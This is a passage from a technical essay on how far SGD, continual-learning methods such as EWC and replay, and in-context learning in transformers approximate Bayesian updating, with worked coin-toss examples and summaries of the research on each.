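With 10,000 examples, batches of 32 and C = 1, the learning rate should be 0.0064. With ten times as much data, it should be a tenth of that, because more evidence should leave less uncertainty. Doubling the right rate doubles the variance, as if the learner had seen only half the data. So there is a Bayesian reason to prefer one learning rate over another for a long run, though not for a single step.

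A network with many weights would need a different learning rate in each direction, so a single shared rate is only a compromise. Mandt and colleagues prove that training with the right matrix of rates gives draws from the exact posterior, but they consider this matrix impractical for many real problems because it has a row and a column for every weight. In tests on small regression models, including one that predicted wine quality, the spread of the weights closely matched their formula.

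The proof rests on four assumptions. The noise in the gradient follows a bell curve, and it stays about the same throughout the region where the weights move. The loss in that region is shaped like a bowl, and the learning rate is small enough that the steps resemble continuous motion. Mandt and colleagues acknowledge that a run often violates these assumptions early in training, when it is hard to say anything general about it.

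The assumptions fit deep networks poorly, even late in a run. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would be equivalent to Langevin sampling if its noise were constant and equally strong in all directions. The amount of noise would then act as a temperature, and only a temperature of 1 gives the posterior. At a temperature of 2, the prior and every toss of the coin would count half as much. But Franzese, Candela and colleagues (2020), in *Isotropic SGD*, point out that the noise in deep networks almost vanishes in many directions and is hard to justify treating as constant. They conclude that the stationary distribution of plain SGD generally differs from the posterior. To correct this, they estimate the batch noise and add just enough artificial noise to make the total equal in all directions within each layer. A developer can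 apply this method to a network that has already finished ordinary training, but it is guaranteed to reach the true posterior only if the estimate is accurate, and only in the limit of an endless run.

### The same answers from different weights

A model's weights affect its users only through its answers, so one could also ask whether SGD produces the same answers as Bayesian inference. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this on small classifiers in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). In their main experiment, they trained a network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones until it made no mistakes on its 10,000 training images, then had it label 100 new images. They trained the network a million times from random starting weights and counted how often each list of 100 labels came up.

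They compared these counts with a Bayesian posterior over the same lists. The posterior probability of a list is how often it would come up among networks with randomly drawn weights, counting only the networks that classify all 10,000 training images correctly. Because almost no random draw would do this, the researchers estimated the probabilities with Gaussian processes, a statistical model that very wide networks resemble.

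Of about 10³⁰ possible lists, the same few tens accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two methods' probabilities for a given list typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Both methods produced 913 of the same lists, which made up 97.7% of the SGD results and 99.96% of the Bayesian ones. The average error rate on the new images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian method. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar measurements, and with several variants of SGD. They conclude that networks generalise well mainly because random weights already tend to produce simple functions, and that SGD adds little to this tendency.

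This is good evidence that training from scratch can produce results that resemble Bayesian inference, at least for small networks with two possible answers. It is weaker evidence about how a model should treat a news report, because the experiment treats every training label as certainly correct and excludes any network that doesn't fit the data. A newsletter that is sometimes wrong would need a likelihood between 0 and 1. The match also appears only across all the million runs together. Each run produces a single network, which has no record of how probable its answers were.

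Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reach an opposing conclusion about the weights. Their result applies to a tiny network that multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight w. If the right product is 6, then u = 1 and w = 6 work as well as u = 2 and w = 3. A posterior gives some probability to every such pair, but Ziyin and colleagues prove that the noise in SGD pushes the weights towards the balanced pair, where both are about 2.45. In their simulation, SGD drove the difference u² − w² to zero, while gradient descent without noise kept it at its starting value and gradient descent with artificial noise let it drift without limit.

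They measure the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for distributions P and Q is the average of log(P/Q) over draws from P. It is zero if the two are identical and infinite if P gives positive probability to a set of outcomes to which Q gives none. In this network, SGD ends up on the line where u and w have equal size. Its distribution therefore puts all its probability on that line, where a posterior spread over the whole plane puts none, so the divergence is infinite in both directions.

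Despite the infinite divergence over weights, SGD could still match the posterior over answers, because every pair of weights with a product of 6 gives the same predictions. It nearly did so for the handwritten digits. But Ziyin and colleagues also find a mismatch in the product. If the learning rate is too high for the batch size, both weights collapse to zero and the network learns nothing. Below that point, more noise can make the weights vary less, whereas the formula of Mandt and colleagues predicts that they vary more. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that SGD is a good Bayesian sampler only at a small learning rate, though they solved the equations only for a minimal linear network. The exchange between u and w also occurs in the attention layers of language models, which relate tokens to one another, so the mismatch over weights probably extends to them, but it is much less clear whether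 the collapse does.

### One new fact in a trained model

All of these results concern either the state a run eventually reaches or the outcome of many runs from fresh starts. A company that wants to teach its model about Joan Pryce starts with one trained model, trains it for perhaps a few hundred steps on a handful of articles, and stops while the weights are still far from a stationary distribution.

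A longer run would not help, because the distribution that a Langevin run settles into does not depend on where the run began. If the developer kept training on the Harwick articles alone until the weights reached that distribution, the weights would be a draw from the posterior given the original prior and those articles, with no influence from earlier training data. The model can still use English after fine-tuning because the run stops long before that point.

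To see what is missing, let D₁ be the old training data and D₂ the new. Bayes' rule for both together is

p(θ | D₁, D₂) ∝ p(D₂ | θ) p(D₁ | θ) p(θ)

This assumes that once the weights are fixed, the old data do not affect the probability of the new. The last two factors, p(D₁ | θ) p(θ), are proportional to the old posterior p(θ | D₁). Taking logarithms gives

log p(θ | D₁, D₂) = log p(D₂ | θ) + log p(θ | D₁) + constant

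Plain fine-tuning follows the gradient of log p(D₂ | θ) and omits the term log p(θ | D₁). The old data still determine the starting point, but no term penalizes moving away from it.

For the coin, suppose D₁ is twenty heads in forty tosses and D₂ is one more head. The new toss contributes a slope of 1 − p, which on its own would keep pushing p towards 1. The old tosses and the uniform prior contribute 21 − 42p. The sum is 22 − 43p, which is zero when p is 22/43 (about 0.512), exactly the Bayesian prediction. A gradient learner that follows the sum stops there, however many times it trains on the last toss.

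So gradient steps can lead to a Bayesian answer if they maximize the right function. Restoring the term for the earlier data would let a model keep more of what it knew, but training would still not distinguish a hoax from a press release.

### Restoring the old data's influence

The old posterior of a large network is far too complicated to store, so each practical method substitutes something simpler. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, uses a quadratic penalty. Training then minimises

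loss on new data + ½ Σⱼ Hⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ*)²

where θⱼ* is the old value of weight j and Hⱼ estimates how sharply the old loss curves as that weight changes. A weight on which the old knowledge depends gets a large Hⱼ and hardly moves, while others move freely. For the coin after forty tosses, H is 42 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10.5. One more head then leads to a prediction of 0.512, the same as the Bayesian's to three decimals. After forty more heads in a row, EWC gives 0.734 and the Bayesian 0.744. The penalty was fitted to the curve at the old weight, and it holds the learner back too much further away.

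With 8 billion weights, EWC needs 8 billion values of H. That number is manageable, but the values leave out how weights depend on each other. EWC penalises raising one weight and lowering another even if the two changes would cancel out.

Variational continual learning stores a spread for each weight along with its value, and updates both. From a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, it picks the q that minimises

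average loss on new data under q + KL(q ‖ old q)

The KL divergence now measures how far the new belief departs from the old one. As evidence accumulates, the spreads shrink and later data move the weights less. In *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction*, Khan (2025) shows that for Gaussians the KL term reduces to a quadratic penalty like that of EWC. He also explains that the method is not exact because real posteriors are rarely Gaussian. Each update therefore replaces the true posterior with the nearest distribution in the family, and the next update uses that approximation as its prior.

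Replay mixes some of the old training examples into the new batches, so it doesn't need a summary of the old posterior. These examples estimate the old loss at the current weights instead of at the old ones. If the developer kept all the old data, this would amount to training on everything together. If the developer kept 2% of it, each example would have to count fifty times to represent the whole, though in practice developers tend to set the mixture by what works. Replay requires access to the old data, which a company that fine-tunes someone else's model often doesn't have.

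Khan brings these methods together in what he calls posterior correction. He starts from the Bayesian learning rule, the derivation of gradient descent and other algorithms that he developed with Rue. Under that rule, a belief about the weights is a product of factors, one for the prior and one for each past example, and each factor acts as a simplified summary of that example's loss. When new data arrive, the exact update, within the chosen family, minimises

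average loss on new data + KL(q ‖ old q) + Σᵢ average of (lossᵢ − summaryᵢ)

The sum covers all the old examples and the prior, and its terms measure how out of date each summary is. Without the sum, this is variational continual learning. In the coin example, the sum corresponds to the gap between the true curve and the quadratic penalty, and including it would correct EWC's 0.734 to 0.744. For a linear model with a full Gaussian belief, the summaries are exact, so the sum is zero, which leaves Bayes' rule.

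Khan also uses the formula to suggest what to store. If the belief is a Gaussian with a fixed spread, the correction has two parts. The first keeps the model's new predictions on old inputs close to its earlier ones. The second depends on the old model's mistakes, and in a network it grows as the weights move. Khan therefore suggests replaying the examples that the old model got badly wrong. For the rest, matching the old model's predictions may be enough, which requires the inputs but not the correct answers. He cites improvements from a similar scheme on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

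He applies the same analysis to the common shortcut of fine-tuning several copies of a language model on different tasks and adding all the changes to the original weights. Simple addition leaves out every correction, but weighting each change by the curvature of the losses restores part of the correction.

### Results on language models

*SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) compared EWC and replay on T5, a language model that Google released in 2019. The model learned text classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic, one after another and was then tested on all of them. One series had four tasks and the other had fifteen. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent, averaged over three task orders.

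| Method | 4 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on one task after another | 28.5 | 7.4 |
| EWC | 47.9 | 44.8 |
| Replay, random examples | 76.9 | 69.1 |
| Replay, most surprising examples | 77.2 | 72.1 |
| Replay, most surprising examples, averaged weights | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| Training on all tasks together | 80.0 | 76.3 |

In the longer series, plain fine-tuning destroyed nearly everything the model had learned. EWC preserved over half of what joint training achieved, and replay, with 2% of the data stored, came much closer to joint training. This fits the derivation, because replay measures the old loss at the current weights, while EWC uses a penalty fitted to the old weights. The comparison is imperfect, because Hazard and colleagues ran the replay methods themselves but took the figures for plain fine-tuning, EWC and joint training from an earlier paper.

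Hazard and colleagues' own method, SuRe, stores the examples to which the model assigns the lowest probability. A Bayesian estimating the old loss would choose examples at random or correct for the biased choice. Hazard and colleagues argue that surprising examples produce the largest gradients, so a small store of them captures more of what the old data would contribute to training. The method in the last replay row adds a second LoRA adapter, whose weights are a running average of the first adapter's weights, to smooth out noise from individual batches. The model uses only this slower adapter to answer.

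The amount of replay also mattered. In another test on the fifteen tasks, with 300 stored examples and no averaging, accuracy was 74.2% when the developers replayed one old example for every two new ones, but 68.4% when they replayed one for every sixteen.

These scores measure how much the model retained, and a model could score well without its beliefs resembling a posterior. The tasks also involved sorting texts into categories, so they don't show how well replay would protect other facts while a model learns about Pryce. SuRe requires clear boundaries between tasks, which a stream of company news doesn't have.

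A method called Progressive Prompts scored highest on the fifteen tasks, at 78.4%. It keeps the model's weights fixed, so new training can't overwrite them. For each task, it learns a separate set of numbers that the model processes as if they were part of the prompt. The method requires knowing which task each question belongs to.

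## How close reading a prompt comes to Bayes' rule

When a model's weights stay fixed, new evidence can affect its answers only through the context. In one sense this effect is Bayesian by definition. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) points out that multiplying a model's next-token probabilities together gives a single joint distribution over strings. The probability of an answer after a prompt is the joint probability of the prompt and the answer, divided by the probability of the prompt. This is the definition of conditional probability, so every language model conditions perfectly on the strings it reads.

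However, any rule for predicting the next token passes this test, even a bad one such as the gradient learner from the coin example. With a learning rate of 1, its successive predictions multiply to 0.042 for HHTT and 0.035 for HTHT, and the probabilities of all sixteen sequences of four tosses sum to one. It conditions correctly on its own joint distribution, but no coin with a fixed chance of heads produces that distribution, because such a coin gives HHTT and HTHT the same probability. A Bayesian with a uniform prior gives both sequences 0.033.

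The joint distribution also covers only strings, so it has no variable for who runs Harwick. After the sentence "Joan Pryce became director of Harwick Pumps in March", a model gives high probability to the kind of text that followed such sentences in its training data. If that data were mostly satire, the model might keep answering "Dole" while conditioning perfectly on the string. To be Bayesian in a useful sense, its answers must change as the posterior probabilities of hypotheses about the company would, and only experiments can show whether they do.

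### Why training favours the posterior predictive

Theory gives good reason to expect a trained model's predictions to roughly follow Bayes' rule. Suppose a developer trains a model on millions of sequences of coin tosses, each from a new coin, with every chance of heads between 0 and 1 equally common. Among the sequences that begin with a head, two thirds have a head on the second toss, because coins that favour heads are more likely to produce the first one. The model's average log loss on that second toss is 0.693 if it predicts 0.5, and 0.637, the lowest possible, if it predicts 2/3. After k heads in n tosses, the best prediction is (k + 1) / (n + 2), which is also the prediction Bayes' rule gives from a uniform prior.

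The same argument works for any collection of tasks. The average log loss is lowest if the model predicts

p(next | text so far) = Σ p(task | text so far) p(next | task, text so far)

where the sum runs over the tasks. This is the posterior predictive, with a prior equal to how often each task occurs in the training data. The developer never has to program Bayes' rule. Ordinary gradient steps, none of which conditions on anything, push the weights towards values that make the model's reading Bayesian. They reach that point exactly only with unlimited data, a large enough network and training that finds the lowest loss.

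*In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) describes two early uses of this idea. Xie and colleagues (2021) studied text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which generate each word from an unseen state, and showed that the language model's error approaches the Bayesian minimum as the number of examples in the prompt grows. Müller and colleagues (2021) used the idea to build practical tools. They sampled artificial datasets from a prior of their choice and trained a network on them, so that it could approximate the posterior predictive for a new dataset just by taking it as input. According to Aswadi and colleagues, TabPFN, a later network of this type, is the current state of the art for predictions from small tables of real data.

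### Small models trained on known tasks

Researchers can check the theory exactly by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on tasks whose posterior they can calculate.

Panwar and colleagues gave a transformer regression problems in which each input was a list of ten numbers. Each prompt contained example inputs with their outputs, and the transformer had to predict the output for a new input. The outputs were calculated from the inputs using ten hidden coefficients, the first of which was 3 in half the prompts and −3 in the other half. The Bayesian prediction averages the estimates for these two cases, weighting each by the posterior probability of that case. From the transformer's predictions, Panwar and colleagues worked out which coefficients it was in effect using. These coefficients were almost identical to the Bayesian ones, however many examples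 the prompt contained.

Two different posteriors with the same average give the same probability for the next toss, so matching predictions don't show that the posteriors match. Aswadi and colleagues therefore examined the whole posterior. They trained a transformer on coins with a uniform prior, had it continue a sequence many times, and recorded the share of heads in each long continuation. With an empty prompt, the shares were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, like the prior. With a prompt of 5 heads and 27 tails, they closely followed the exact posterior, whose average is 6/34, or about 0.18.

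A model can update correctly and still have an unhelpful prior. Suppose every training coin landed heads either 25% or 75% of the time. After twenty heads in forty tosses, a Bayesian who knows only these two types considers them equally probable and predicts heads with probability 0.5. One more head raises her prediction to 0.625, while a Bayesian with a uniform prior moves only to 0.512. If the coin is fair, the first Bayesian's predictions will never settle at 0.5.

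In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with two Bayesian predictors. The memorizing predictor considers only the tasks seen in training, while the generalizing predictor uses the broader distribution those tasks came from. They trained the transformers on three kinds of problem: estimating the contents of an urn, linear regression and classification. The models behaved like the memorizing predictor when there were few training tasks and like the generalizing predictor when there were many. At intermediate numbers of tasks, they started closer to the generalizing predictor and came to behave like the memorizing one after more training.

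The intermediate case is odd because the memorizing predictor has the lower loss on the training tasks, so training ought to favour it from the start. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute the delay to that predictor's complexity, since it has to store every task. They treat the model as an average of the two predictors, weighted by how well each fits the data and how simple it is. Their formula, which has three adjustable numbers, predicts the transformer's answers almost perfectly throughout training without using its weights. The model's answers are close to Bayesian, but the prior depends on the stage of training as well as the training data.

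Panwar and colleagues also found a useful departure from Bayes' rule. With enough variety in training, their transformers could handle types of function that were absent from the training data. A strict Bayesian could not do this if her prior gave those functions zero probability, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. A language model is in this situation whenever a prompt describes something unlike anything in its training text.

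### Consistency in pretrained language models

Language models learn from ordinary text, for which nobody can write down the true prior. One alternative is to check whether a model's own probabilities fit together. Bayes' rule for two hypotheses is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For the newsletter's report about Pryce, prior odds of 0.05/0.95 and a likelihood ratio of 30 give posterior odds of 1.58, which matches the earlier probability of 0.61. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues obtained these three quantities from a model in separate conversations and scored how well they agreed. They tested several models from five families that had been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. The larger and more capable models updated more consistently with the theorem.

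This is evidence that models trained on real text read prompts in a Bayesian way, but it concerns only internal consistency. A model that assumed the newsletter printed false items as often as true ones could ignore the report about Pryce and still be consistent. The trend with size also doesn't show how far the best models still are from Bayes' rule.

### Predictions that drift

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a test that does not require knowing a model's prior. A Bayesian with a uniform prior who has seen one head gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the second toss. If that toss lands heads, she will move to 3/4 for the third, and if it lands tails, to 1/2. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, her current probability of heads on the third toss is

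2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

which equals her probability for the second. She learns nothing by imagining a toss that hasn't happened. Falck and colleagues call this the martingale property:

p(zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) for every k

The gradient learner fails slightly. After one head it gives 0.623 for the second toss, but its average prediction for the third is 0.617.

Every exchangeable sequence has the martingale property. Bruno de Finetti proved that predictions for an infinite exchangeable sequence always match those of a Bayesian with some prior over hidden chances. So a model that violates the martingale property isn't treating the observations as exchangeable, and no prior over the coin's chance of heads can explain its predictions.

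Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that has results from 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to generate the other 50, so that it can decide whether to stop the trial early. The generated results contain no new information, so they should not change the drug's estimated effect on average. If they do, Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

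Three experiments tested models that included Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first, each model read 50 simulated coin flips and continued the sequence. Over continuations of 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Deviations were more frequent over 100 flips. The second experiment used numbers drawn from a bell curve, and every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated in the main test. The third used written descriptions of patients. Patients with a certain symptom had a disease 70% of the time, and those without it 30%. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the Bayesian range.

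Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly uncertainty shrank as the prompt grew. With a hundred times as much data, the spread of a Bayesian's estimates should be about a tenth as wide. The spread shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few observations. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to Bayesian behavior.

These results refute the claim that the models are exactly Bayesian about such data, but the practical importance of the long continuations is less clear. Falck and colleagues note that small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, the chance that it makes at least one is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. A user who asks for one answer about Harwick's director needs far fewer steps. A Bayesian could also fail the test if she suspected that the outcomes followed a pattern,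 since she would then not consider them exchangeable. That explanation is weak for the patient data, because nothing in a list of separate patients suggests that their order matters. The tested models date from 2023 or earlier, so current models may not fail in the same ways.

### How much a model thinks its evidence is worth

More recent models still have trouble with the amount of evidence. Li and colleagues measured evidence weight, the number of new observations that a belief is worth, in nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Each model first received evidence about a coin, either as a record of every toss or as a summary of the counts. It then saw m new tosses and gave a new estimate. Li and colleagues fitted the estimates to

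estimate = c + aπ + Sκ

where π is the share of heads in the old evidence and κ the share in the new. The coefficient a measures how much influence the old evidence keeps, and S measures the influence of the new. The evidence weight is m × a/S. A Bayesian who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more predicts (1 + 64π + 16κ) / 82, so a/S is 4 and the evidence weight is 64.

Across the nine models, 64 observations counted as between 20 and 53 observations when given as a record, and as between 9 and 151 when given as a summary. The table shows the results for five of the larger models when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses and when asked how probable heads was on the next toss.

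| Model | Record, next hundred | Summary, next hundred | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |
| Bayesian | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

A larger model came no closer than a smaller one to treating a summary of 64 tosses as 64 observations. The result also depended on the wording of the question, although both versions had the same answer in different forms. In Qwen3.5-397B, the summary had the same effect as 9 observations with one version and 25 with the other.

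When Li and colleagues put the sixteen new tosses on the same line as the old record instead of on a separate line, the new tosses had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B's prediction for the next toss.

A test that varied a source's reliability is closer to the Harwick example. The prompt gave a source's estimate of the coin's chance of heads, along with the source's past accuracy, which was either 95% or 55%. A Bayesian would discount the less reliable source from the start, and would abandon either source's estimate if the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models tested, only Qwen3-32B did both.

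These errors affect notes files. Suppose Harwick's maintenance log lists 64 pump tests, 16 of which failed, and a model replaces the log with the note "16 of 64 tests failed". Then 12 of the next 16 tests fail. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would raise the estimated failure rate from 0.26 to 0.35. A model that treats the note as worth 9 tests would raise it to about 0.56, and one that treats the note as worth 151 tests would raise it to only about 0.30. Li and colleagues found no single correction that works across models, because some give a summary too much weight and others give it too little.

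They suggest that the models re-estimate the amount of evidence behind an answer from whatever text they attend to, rather than storing a count. To test this, they blocked the later positions in Llama-3.1-8B from attending to the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record. The model had already used those 48 tosses in processing the remaining 16, so a stored count could have survived. But the model's belief kept only 29% of its evidence weight and 34% of its effect on the prediction.

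Written reasoning largely solved the problem. Three models, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B, wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. Their answers then gave the 64 observations the weight of 58 to 67, whether they came as a record or as a summary. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total. So a model can come close to Bayesian updating by doing the arithmetic in its context, even if it doesn't when it answers immediately. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, although users can't switch off Claude's reasoning step. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record.

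### Gradient descent inside the prompt

Some researchers argue that reading a prompt is itself a form of gradient descent. If so, learning through the prompt and learning through the weights would differ less than they appear to. The argument concerns attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token use information from the others. An attention layer compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens, then adds up those tokens' values, weighted by how well their keys match the query.

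von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, prove that one such layer can reproduce a gradient step exactly. The prompt contains N examples, each with an input xᵢ and an output yᵢ. The task is to find a coefficient W such that Wx predicts y. Starting from W = 0, one gradient step on the squared error gives

W = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

so the prediction for a new input x is

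Wx = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢx)

Attention also calculates the right-hand side if the keys are the inputs xᵢ, the query is x and the values are the outputs yᵢ. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), with η/N = 0.2, the gradient step gives W = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2 and predicts 6 for an input of 3. Attention makes the same prediction without changing any of the model's weights. It multiplies 3 by each example input to get 3 and 6, then uses these products to weight the outputs 2 and 4, which gives 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6.

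The proof requires linear attention, which leaves out the softmax that standard transformers apply to attention scores. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems, it learned weights equivalent to those in their construction and performed as well as one step of gradient descent. Several layers could do better than plain gradient descent by also correcting for the curvature of the loss. The researchers expect these findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process" in full transformers.

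Even in this simple setting, one gradient step is not Bayesian updating. Suppose W has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise in the outputs has variance 0.5. The posterior average is then

Σ yᵢxᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + 0.5)

For the two examples above, the posterior average is 10/5.5, or 1.82, close to the 2 from the gradient step. For the examples (2, 4) and (4, 8), the posterior average is 1.95, but a gradient step with the same learning rate gives 8. The results differ because the Bayesian calculation divides by a quantity that grows with the inputs, while the layer uses a fixed learning rate that is a compromise across all the problems it was trained on.

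Several steps with corrections for curvature can come closer to the posterior average, so gradient descent might be how a transformer carries out approximate Bayesian inference. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) reports that Akyürek and colleagues (2022) found gradient descent only in small models, while larger ones gave the Bayes-optimal answer. Von Oswald and colleagues interpreted larger models as performing gradient descent with extra transformations of the data. The two descriptions may be compatible, because Bayes-optimality describes a model's answer and gradient descent describes how the model computes it.

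### A prompt as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, drop the requirement of linear attention. A transformer consists of blocks, and in each block an attention layer feeds its output to a small neural network. Let W be the first table of weights in that network, x the last token of the input and C the text before it. A(x) is the output of the attention layer at that token without the context, and A(C, x) is the output with it. Dherin and colleagues prove that the block gives the same output for x without the context if W changes by

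ΔW = (W ΔA) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖², where ΔA = A(C, x) − A(x)

The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, and ‖A(x)‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in A(x). The change has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row, so it is even simpler than a typical LoRA adapter.

For a small example, let W be the row (2, 1), and suppose the context changes the attention output from (1, 0) to (1, 3). With the context, the original weights give 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. The difference in attention output, ΔA, is (0, 3), so W ΔA is 3 and ΔW is (3, 0). Adding ΔW to W gives the new weights (5, 1), which, applied to the output without the context, also give 5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 5. In their experiments, a one-block transformer made the same predictions with the prompt as with the altered weights and no prompt.

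The formula is exact, but ΔW depends on x as well as on the context. When the context contains the press release about Pryce, questions about the director and the factory generally require different changes to W, so a developer can't replace the press release with a single saved ΔW. Dherin and colleagues also limit the theorem to a single block and the first generated token.

They go on to describe the effect of adding one context token at a time as gradient descent:

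Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − h∇Lᵢ(Wᵢ₋₁), with h = 1/‖A(x)‖² and Lᵢ(W) = trace(ΔᵢᵀW)

The trace here multiplies matching entries of Δᵢ and W and adds the products. Δᵢ is a matrix the same size as W, equal to minus the change caused by the next token, divided by h. The gradient of this loss is Δᵢ, so each step produces exactly the required change. But a linear loss with the right slope at each step could describe any series of changes, including ones that make the predictions worse. The loss does not measure how badly the model predicts the token. This part of the result is therefore weak evidence that reading resembles fine-tuning.

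In a more informative, direct comparison, they trained a one-block transformer on simple linear functions, then either put examples of a new function in the prompt or fine-tuned the network's weights on the same examples. The error on a test question fell similarly in both cases, although the curves were not identical.

### Objections from real language models

Shen and colleagues accept the evidence that some set of transformer weights can carry out gradient descent, but they think it gives little support to the claim that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. Many experiments train a transformer only on prompts made of regression examples, while a language model learns from ordinary text.

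They also looked for signs of the proposed mechanism in real models. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would require more than 99.99% of the weights that produce keys and queries to be zero, but the actual share of values near zero is much lower. The construction also contains the factor η/N, which depends on the number of examples, and doesn't explain how the model would obtain that number. In GPT-J, another language model, the ability to learn from a prompt stayed roughly constant over a period of training in which the weights kept changing. This would be hard to explain with a mechanism that requires one particular set of weights.

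Shen and colleagues then compared the two routes by giving LLaMA-7B eight labelled news items in ten different orders and measuring how much its output probabilities varied. The order mattered more when the items were in the prompt than when the model was fine-tuned on them, even with fine-tuning methods that take one example at a time. This is also evidence against exact Bayesian reading, because a Bayesian who considers the examples exchangeable would ignore their order.

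The answers also differed. Shen and colleagues compared the ten most probable next tokens after prompting with the ten after fine-tuning on the same examples. These lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the examples in different orders. Prompting was usually more accurate. On the news items, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy, and fine-tuning needed 512 examples to reach 69%, comparable to prompting with only a few. Shen and colleagues think the model probably recognises the task from the examples and relies on what it already knows about that task.

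This is strong evidence that prompting LLaMA-7B is not equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model on the same examples. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent on some smaller model encoded in the weights. Shen and colleagues tried to imitate that by fine-tuning part of a single layer, but they could not test every possible part. They also fine-tuned for 200 passes through the examples, which might produce a very different result from the few steps that a prompt could trigger. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

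### Why the routes still differ

Even if attention layers do carry out gradient steps, reading a prompt would still differ from fine-tuning, because pretraining directly optimises how a model uses what it reads. It scores the model on how well it uses earlier text to predict later text. If signs that a source is unreliable help with that prediction, the loss favours weights that use them. Ordinary pretraining doesn't test how the model's answers would change after a later gradient step on one press release. A company that puts the news about Pryce in the prompt therefore uses a way of updating that training has improved over a vast number of documents, whereas fine-tuning on the news applies a general formula.

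That is the best reason to expect reading to come closer to Bayes' rule, but it also explains some of the failures. Pretraining rewards accurate predictions of text, and text about a hoax may well continue as if the hoax were true. The model's prior therefore reflects what people write, which can differ from what is likely to be true. Ordinary text also does little to train a model to make exactly the same estimate from a record of 64 tosses as from a summary of its counts.

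Another advantage of reading is that the evidence stays in the context, where the model can re-examine it. It can count the failed pump tests or compare the dates of two reports before it answers. A notes file should therefore keep counts, dates and sources along with its conclusions, and the model should work through them in writing when the amount of evidence matters.

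## What weight updates do to related beliefs

After a model is fine-tuned on a press release, only the changes to its weights remain, and these usually affect more than one answer. If the release announces that Joan Pryce has become director of Harwick Pumps, she probably now signs the company's annual report and has probably left her previous job. A good update would change the model's answers about both without changing its answer that water boils at 100 degrees.

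A Bayesian gets this from her joint probabilities. Once she accepts a claim A, her probability for another claim B is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

which differs from P(B) only if her hypotheses connect the two claims. A small gradient step on a text A also changes the probability of every other text B, by roughly

change in log p(B) ≈ η ∇log p(A) · ∇log p(B)

The dot means multiplying the two slopes for each weight and adding up the products. For example, in a model with two weights, log p(A) might have slopes of 2 and 1. If log p(B) has slopes of 1 and −3, the sum is 2 − 3 = −1, so a training step on A with a learning rate of 0.1 makes B about 10% less probable. If log p(B) has slopes of 1 and 1 instead, the sum is 3, and the same step makes B about 35% more probable. So training on A makes B more probable if the model uses the same weights for both in similar ways, whether or not A is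 evidence for B. Pretraining probably encourages a model to share weights between related things, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

### An edited model and an ideal Bayesian

Hase and colleagues measured how far an edited model departs from the Bayesian standard. Nobody knows the right posterior for a commercial model's training text, so they trained a small transformer, with 83 million weights, on a corpus they generated. Its 204 million tokens are simple statements about people and things from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A typical statement is "Grace Stone Coates educated at" followed by the name of an institution. Some statements deliberately name the wrong institution. A person's occupation depends on their place of education, because the researchers drew it at random from the occupations Wikidata lists for people who studied there. Four other relations work similarly,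 including citizenship, which depends on place of birth.

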